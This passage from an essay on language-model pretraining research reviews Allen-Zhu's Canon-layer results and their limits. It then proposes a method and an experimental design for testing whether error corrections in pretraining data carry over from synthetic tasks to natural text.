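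The size of the effect can also change with the size of the model. Allen-Zhu measured how many fewer training tokens a model with Canon layers needed to reach the final MMLU score of the model without them:

| | 1.3 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 trillion tokens | 25% | 32% | 28% |
| GLA, 1 trillion tokens | 62% | 40% | 24% |

At 8 billion parameters, the savings are similar, but only GLA's shrink as the model grows. On a logarithmic scale of model size, a straight line through GLA's first and last values would reach zero at about 25 billion parameters. The decline is already slowing, so the saving may well persist beyond that size. Comparing several sizes revealed the decline, but three are too few to establish whether or where the saving would end.

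The follow-up has other limits. The Transformers with Canon layers also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the gain can't be credited to the layers alone. Allen-Zhu trained each model at two or three learning rates rather than with several seeds, and tested the models only before fine-tuning. He also designed the layers and the synthetic tasks, ran both checks and chose which predictions to test. He has published the evaluations of all 64 models and the weights of the 16 Transformers, so others can examine his results. Two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin 535B-A23B, have since added similar short-range mixing, but this doesn't show whether or how much it helps.

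Results from other controlled data are also mixed. The chess study found a similar relation between pretraining and later gains in mathematics. Training on brackets before natural text reliably improved performance on general benchmarks, but not on grammar.

The success of Canon layers makes it more plausible that synthetic tasks can rank architectures. It provides much less evidence about retry data, because all 64 models trained on the same corpus. In the follow-up, Allen-Zhu repeats that pretraining data should include corrections and recommends including other reasoning examples early as well, but the runs don't test either recommendation.

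### A procedure for arguing transfer

A researcher who wants to extend a synthetic result to natural text can build the argument in four steps:

1. Name the mechanism that produces the effect in the synthetic setting.
2. List the differences between the synthetic and natural text that could strengthen, weaken or reverse that mechanism.
3. Predict the result in a corpus that mixes the two, and write down beforehand what would count as a failure.
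4. Test the prediction with several mixtures and several model sizes.

How retry data works should be studied first because it determines which differences between synthetic and natural text matter. If retry data teaches a model which quantities are ready to compute, the wording of the corrections may hardly matter, but the problems must consist of steps that depend on one another. If it teaches the model to replace wrong steps, the kind of error matters more. The test that forbids the model to cancel steps would help to distinguish these explanations before anyone runs a larger experiment.

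"Corrections belong in pretraining" also combines two claims, that corrections help and that they help more in pretraining than later. The iGSM experiments support the first for that task but give little support for the second, because retry data worked about as well after error-free pretraining as during pretraining. In the follow-up, Allen-Zhu writes that training all the weights later fails unless it lasts about as long as pretraining. The main iGSM comparison did not test a shorter period of later training.

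For the second step, several differences could change the result:

| Retry data in iGSM | Corrections in natural text | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps are random | People often make the same mistakes | The model may learn the mistake |
| Corrections are frequent | Corrections may be rare | The model may see too few to learn from |
| The comparison corpus has none | The comparison corpus has some | Additional corrections may add little |
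| A step breaks off before it has a value | A right value replaces a wrong one | The model needs a different skill |
| One token marks every correction | The wording varies | The model learns more slowly, but perhaps more generally |

Training on errors followed by corrections could make a model less accurate if the errors are popular misconceptions. Models rarely repeat the random errors in synthetic retry data because each one is improbable. But if most discussions of a fact in natural text begin with the same false statement, a model may learn that statement as the most probable way to begin. Masking the false statements during training would reduce this risk, and comparing models trained with and without masking would show how large it is.

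### Testing corrections in a mixed corpus

Suppose that several models are each trained on a corpus of 90% ordinary web text and 10% worked solutions to simple arithmetic problems in varied wording. The corpora differ only in how many solutions contain a wrong value that the text then corrects, and in when those solutions appear. The corrected solutions make up 0%, 0.02%, 0.2% or 2% of the whole corpus. They are spread throughout pretraining in half of the corpora that include them, and all come in the last fifth of pretraining in the other half. At 2%, every solution in that last fifth contains a correction. The rest of the 10% is error-free solutions to the same problems, padded to the same length.

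The predictions should distinguish between the possible mechanisms. If the corrections teach the model to replace wrong values, the share of its own errors that it corrects should rise with the dose, including on problems whose wording does not occur in the added solutions. If they mainly improve first attempts, the model should make fewer errors but correct about the same share of them. Based on the iGSM results, timing should also make little difference when corrections are plentiful. Those results give no basis for a prediction at small doses, where timing may matter more.

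The researcher also needs to choose a threshold, such as an increase of 5 percentage points in the share of errors corrected at the 2% dose. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, three seeds per arm are enough to detect that difference. The test problems must be easy enough for the models to solve some of them, or the result will be as uninformative as the one for chains of two links. The test should also include right answers, and the study should report results for both inserted errors and errors the model makes itself.

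With seven arms, three seeds and three model sizes, the experiment needs 63 runs. These would take about 6,000 GPU-hours in total if the models have 100 million, 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters and train on 20 tokens per parameter. This estimate uses Allen-Zhu's figure of 5,200 GPU-hours per billion parameters per trillion tokens. Small models use the hardware less efficiently, so the actual total would be higher, but one of his 8-billion-parameter runs alone took about 40,000 GPU-hours.

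If the models corrected more of their own errors in unfamiliar wording, especially when the corrections were spread throughout pretraining, the claim would be well supported at these model sizes. If the timing made no difference, corrections would still be worth including, but developers could add them near the end, where they take less compute to test and revise. If the improvement appeared only in the wording of the added solutions, the models would have learned a format rather than a general ability to correct errors. If the improvement shrank from the smallest model to the largest, a larger run would be needed before anyone recommended the change to developers.

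Developers also fine-tune their models before releasing them, so the researcher should give every arm the same fine-tuning and measure again. Fine-tuning on a few thousand corrections might bring all the arms to the same level. In that case, corrections in pretraining would affect the pretrained model but make little difference to the released model.
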